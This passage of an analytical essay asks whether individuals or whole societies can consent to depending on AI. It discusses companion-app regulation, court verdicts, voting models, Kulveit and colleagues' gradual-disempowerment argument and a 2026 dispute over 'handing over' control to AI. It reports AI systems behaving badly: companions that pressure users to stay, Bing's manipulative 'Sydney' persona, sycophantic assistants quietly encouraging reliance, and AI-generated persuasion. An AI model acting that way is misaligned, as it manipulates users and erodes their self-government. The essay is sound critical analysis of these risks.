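| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Could treat his staying as unfairly obtained, and might let him switch the behavior off |
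| KIDS Act | Proposed | Nothing directly, because he is an adult |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Nothing, because he knows it is an AI and is not a minor |

### What American courts have decided

The leading American case concerns social media rather than chatbots. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health, in a $6 million verdict. According to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury determined that Meta designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported that a judge refused to set the verdict aside in June 2026. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported within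 days that YouTube had also appealed.

The verdict matters because it places the fault in the design, much as Graff's comparison with negligence would, but it has less bearing on the choices of adults. The plaintiff says she became addicted as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and hardly anyone thinks a child's consent to such a risk would clear a company. An adult who sued over an AI companion would face the American counterpart of *volenti*, assumption of risk, which in its traditional form defeats a claim if the person knew of the danger and accepted it. Companies would then have an incentive to disclose risks in order to shift the blame, which is another reason to ask whether users understood the warning and not merely whether they received it. Mills counts five wrongful-death suits against companion apps that ended in settlements,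 which leave the question of consent undecided.

### Overriding competent adults

Critics say that rules like these treat adults as children. The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that a definition that refers to "excessive" use could cover gripping novels and television. The underlying moral objection is that the Commission seems to have no business intervening when adults like an app that pressures them to stay.

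The point about diagnosis is fair, and legislators would do better to avoid a medical word for features that most people use without losing control. But AI optimized for engagement differs from a novel because its developers can test several versions on users and keep the one that holds their attention longest. A rule against fake notifications or concealed aims also doesn't depend on a theory of addiction, because it is meant to stop people from being misled.

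A soft paternalist, who would protect people only from choices that are not voluntary enough, can answer the moral objection by considering what each rule takes away. Disclosure takes nothing away from the user. An off switch leaves the begging app available to anyone who enjoys it. Turning the feature off by default also leaves it available, though some people who would have liked it will never find it. A ban on nagging people to reverse a decision restricts the company and takes something away only from users who wanted to be nagged.

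The reply doesn't justify every measure. Extending the KIDS Act's limit on memory to adults would deprive informed people of a companion that remembers them, which many of them value. Only hard paternalism or an argument about harm to others could support that. Compulsory courses are a borderline case. They delay everyone, including people who already know the risks, and would be absurd for someone who wants help with one letter to a landlord. Feinberg's sliding standard suggests requiring them only for higher-stakes products, such as a companion designed for nightly use, and letting people skip the lesson if they can already pass the test.

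## Whether a whole society can consent to dependence

The safeguards discussed so far protect individual users from choices that mainly affect them. But reliance on AI also spreads through workplaces, schools and governments, and the argument from consent can be extended to say that if humanity becomes dependent on AI, it has only itself to blame because it chose to depend. This is true only if many millions of separate choices amount to one choice made by everyone.

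### Why separate choices don't add up

Maya agreed to get help with her messages, but she never faced a choice about depending on it long term. Similarly, the members of her society have each decided whether to use some product for some purpose, but nobody has asked them how much of their society's work, judgment and company should come from AI.

People can each make a sensible choice and still produce a result they all oppose. Suppose the 1,000 residents of a town used to take their troubles to one another. Anyone who switches to an AI assistant gains 5 points of relief but makes each of the other 999 residents 0.01 points worse off, because they have one fewer neighbor in the habit of listening. Switching is better for each resident whatever the others do. Once everyone has switched, each has gained 5 points and lost 999 × 0.01, or about 10, so everyone is about 5 points worse off than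 before. Nobody was deceived, and everyone consented to using the assistant, but that consent didn't cover the losses caused by other people's choices.

Other people's choices can also make it harder to refuse AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine how humanity might lose influence over its own institutions without any AI system seizing power. They expect that as AI takes over more conversation and entertainment, people who avoid it will find it harder to take part. People might be able to access some parts of culture only through AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

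Suppose Maya's sister refuses to use AI, while her employer, her bank and most of her friends adopt it. Maya can't consent on her sister's behalf. Democracies do bind people who disagree, but they can justify this because those people had a vote and may try to reverse the result. When AI is adopted through millions of purchases, the sister has no vote and no comparable way to reverse the result. She also doesn't consent simply by staying in the society. The philosopher David Hume rejected a similar claim about citizens and governments in 1748. He argued that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

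Later generations cannot consent to dependence in advance, and people who grow up dependent will judge it by preferences it helped to shape. These problems can't rule out every lasting decision, since each generation inherits languages, cities and constitutions it never chose. It is more reasonable to require that later generations be able to undo what they inherit.

Opinion polls also suggest that people can use AI without approving of the combined result of everyone's use. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,000 Americans on the futures that AI companies describe as success. In that poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions,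 and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Many of these people probably use AI themselves, which is consistent with their answers, just as someone can drive to work and vote for fewer cars in the city.

Polls on hypothetical futures have limits. Roser (2026) warns in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that small changes in wording can shift the answers a lot, so he compared five surveys that asked different questions. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. These results don't show what people would decide after long discussion, but they make it hard to treat usage figures as evidence of public approval.

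Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, has argued that it is a mistake to ask what "we" want from AI. "There is no 'we' who 'decides' questions such as these," he wrote in an essay quoted by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member. He may be right about how history works, but his point counts equally against the argument from consent, since a whole society's consent would also require a "we" that decides.

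Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* is more optimistic, arguing that markets and civil society give people what they want better than collective decisions do, because individuals and communities can choose differently. That is often true when a choice affects only the person who makes it, but in the invented town each choice also affects other people. The argument also assumes that sellers haven't shaped what people want.

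### When errors no longer cancel out

A society can vote on its overall dependence on AI, and large groups can vote well even when their members judge poorly. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is more reliable than any single voter. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right, because independent errors largely cancel out.

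Suppose a country relies too much on AI and holds a vote on whether it does. Without AI influence, each voter has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose each voter instead has an assistant that changes the minds of a fifth of the people who would have disagreed with it. If half the assistants lean toward reliance and half lean against it, a voter's chance of being right is 48% (60% × 0.8) with the first kind and 68% with the second, or 58% on average. If all the assistants lean toward reliance, every voter's chance is 48%. The table gives the chance that the majority is right.

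| | Average voter | 101 voters | 1,001 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistants | 60% | 98% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Assistants lean both ways | 58% | 95% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| All lean toward reliance | 48% | 34% | 10% | Under 0.01% |

The assistants are equally persuasive in both cases and differ only in which way they lean. When they all lean the same way, adding voters makes the result worse, because the majority of a larger group repeats the error more reliably.

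This requires the assistants to change the minds of more than one in six of the people who would have been right, enough to bring a voter's chance of being right below 50%. If they change fewer, a large electorate still gets the answer right. Real voters have never been independent, since they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties. The outcome depends on how much of the shared influence comes from a few sources that lean the same way.

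In the example, the question also has a right answer that doesn't depend on what the voters want. That is reasonable for a factual question, such as whether hospitals could still function if the AI systems failed. But when the systems shape what people want, voters may report their wants accurately, so there is no error for the count to correct. This is the circularity problem on the scale of a country. Markets have the same weakness. If people stop paying for human tutors, companies will conclude that people prefer AI tutors, but sales figures can't show whether people prefer them because they are better or because the systems created the preference. Societies usually change course through markets and votes, and both would reflect preferences that the systems helped to form.

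### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human preferences could also lose their effect on institutions. People now keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with their interests explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these institutions have never been able to function without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has reason to keep them educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. States that depend on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits.

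Their account of culture bears most directly on consent. They treat ideas, habits and stories as competing to spread from person to person, some by helping the people who adopt them and others by exploiting those people's weaknesses. All of these needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited the damage. If AI systems increasingly write, select and pass on culture, an idea could spread without benefiting any human community.

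Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and people could then easily prompt other companies' models to behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but the pattern lasted partly because AI models reproduced it easily.

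A separate danger is that AI could produce and test new forms of persuasion faster than people learn to resist them. Societies took decades to learn to deal with spam and online radicalization. People might still enjoy the resulting culture. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists are producing remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They don't consider such an outcome obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people much less able to steer their culture.

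Using one institution to protect another may only move the problem. If the state regulates culture to protect people's preferences, it gains power over those preferences. If voters get more power over the state, whatever has shaped the voters gains power too.

Feedback from human preferences could therefore fail in two ways. In most of Kulveit and colleagues' account, preferences lose influence because institutions no longer need people. In the voting example, preferences still matter but are no longer independent of the AI systems. The second failure could hasten the first, because people who have come to like an arrangement are unlikely to object as their influence shrinks. These arguments rest on incentives and historical parallels rather than measurements. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, calls the likelihood of such scenarios very uncertain.

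### Noticing, rivalry and older cultures

Critics reply that people would notice if things went badly wrong. As long as AI systems don't lie about their actions, owners could see what their companies were doing, and a politician could win an election by promising to stop it. This reply is strong for harms such as hunger, unemployment or lost savings, which people recognize whatever they have learned to like. It is weaker for losses that matter only to people who still value what they lost, such as the ability to make decisions without help. Noticing a harm may also not be enough to stop it. A manager who sees that handing decisions to AI is hurting her customers will lose business if she stops and her rivals don't.

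Rival systems will probably also pull people in different directions on many subjects. Companies in different countries train their models differently, and a sycophantic assistant agrees with whoever is using it, which would push people's views further apart. That would be much like the second row of the table. But all the companies that sell assistants gain if people bring their questions to an assistant. Cigarette makers competed fiercely over brands, and none of them gained when people gave up smoking. An assistant could encourage reliance without ever mentioning it, by making it easier to ask than to think. The experiments described in earlier sections didn't test whether real assistants from different companies shift users' wants in the same direction.

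The third reply is that cultures have always shaped what their members want. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and note that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies. If outside influence on people's wants invalidated a vote, no vote would ever have been valid. But people raised in one culture could usually look at another, or remember how their grandparents lived, and ask whether they were missing anything. If the same few systems advise people nearly everywhere, such comparisons become harder to make. People who refuse AI are then useful to the rest of society, which can look at their lives and see what it has given up and gained.

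### Could any process be good enough?

Feinberg holds that a choice must be more voluntary the greater the harm it risks and the harder that harm is to reverse. By this standard, a whole society's consent to irreversible dependence would have to be exceptionally voluntary. People would need to consider the dependence as a whole, understand it and be free to refuse it, preferably before the systems had shaped what they want.

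Existing procedures meet only some of these requirements.

- A general election settles dozens of issues at once, so the winner can't claim that voters approved of dependence in particular.
- A referendum could ask about the total, but a majority would bind those who refuse, and many voters would ask an assistant to explain the issue.
- In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear evidence and discuss it at length. They would be better informed than most voters, but they can't give consent for everyone else.
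- Repeated votes, years apart, would normally show that a wish is stable. If reliance grew in the meantime, though, each vote would be less independent of the systems than the one before.

No actual process can consult people who haven't been born, so none could make irreversible dependence consensual. But a country can rely heavily on AI and still keep the ability to stop. It could train enough people to do essential work, test from time to time whether it can manage without the systems, and make sure that people who refuse AI can still use a bank or see a doctor. Ordinary democratic decisions would then be good enough, because later voters could reverse them.

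Those voters would need to know how dependent their society had become. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much of popular culture people still create, and how common and deep relationships with AI have become. Governments would have to publish the changes since the beginning, not just since last year, for the same reason that Maya would need to see her whole two years.

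Supporters of faster adoption can object that delay also does irreversible harm, since people who die of a disease that AI would have cured never agreed to wait. That is a serious objection to delaying medical research, but it doesn't show that society has consented to dependence. In an emergency, doctors may presume the consent of an unconscious patient, but not of a conscious one who is refusing. Most cures also don't require a country to give up its ability to stop relying on AI.

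### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it is logical for people to drive far less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

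Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei answered that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

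Amodei's distinction is sound for any one task, but tasks that people delegate one at a time can add up to a form of government that nobody voted for. If AI systems draft the laws, advise the ministers and run the agencies, elections can continue while deciding less and less. Amodei's critics, however, have few alternatives to offer. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better plan, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

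Some people openly defend handing control to AI. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagines that "we" have built a godlike AI and determined "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity comes in. The word "our" obscures the fact that only a tiny group could check such a system, and everyone else would have to take their word for it.

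Some people have stopped resisting dependence on AI because they think it is inevitable, which isn't the same as consenting to it. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) considers how people can keep control of their institutions as AI takes over more of what they do. In the Harvard lecture on which he based the essay, Ball said of the AI industry's expectation that machines will sideline humans, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable" (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). That intuition may be mistaken. *All Watched Over* (2026) argues that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but that legislators and institutions can still choose how to balance efficiency, safety and individual autonomy.

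### Absent consent and bad outcomes

A dependent society may not be a bad one, even if nobody consented to it. No generation voted to depend on writing or antibiotics, and few people would give them up. 80,000 Hours grants that people might flourish in a society run by benevolent AI, and one objection it lists to its own concern is that such a future could be as good as others. A society could also agree to dependence by the best procedure available and still lose most of what made its future worth having.

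Without humanity's consent, a company or government can't answer complaints about dependence on AI by saying that humanity wanted it. It has to show that dependence is good for people, using evidence other than approval that the AI systems helped to produce. Anyone who claims that dependence is bad also has to support that claim, which requires a view about what makes a future valuable.

Kulveit and colleagues hold that even if people lived no worse than today, losing the power to direct resources toward their own ends would be an enormous loss of human potential. On that view, people who lose self-government without being asked are both wronged and harmed, because self-government is part of a good future. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go can reject that view, but would still have to explain why institutions that no longer needed people would keep treating them well.
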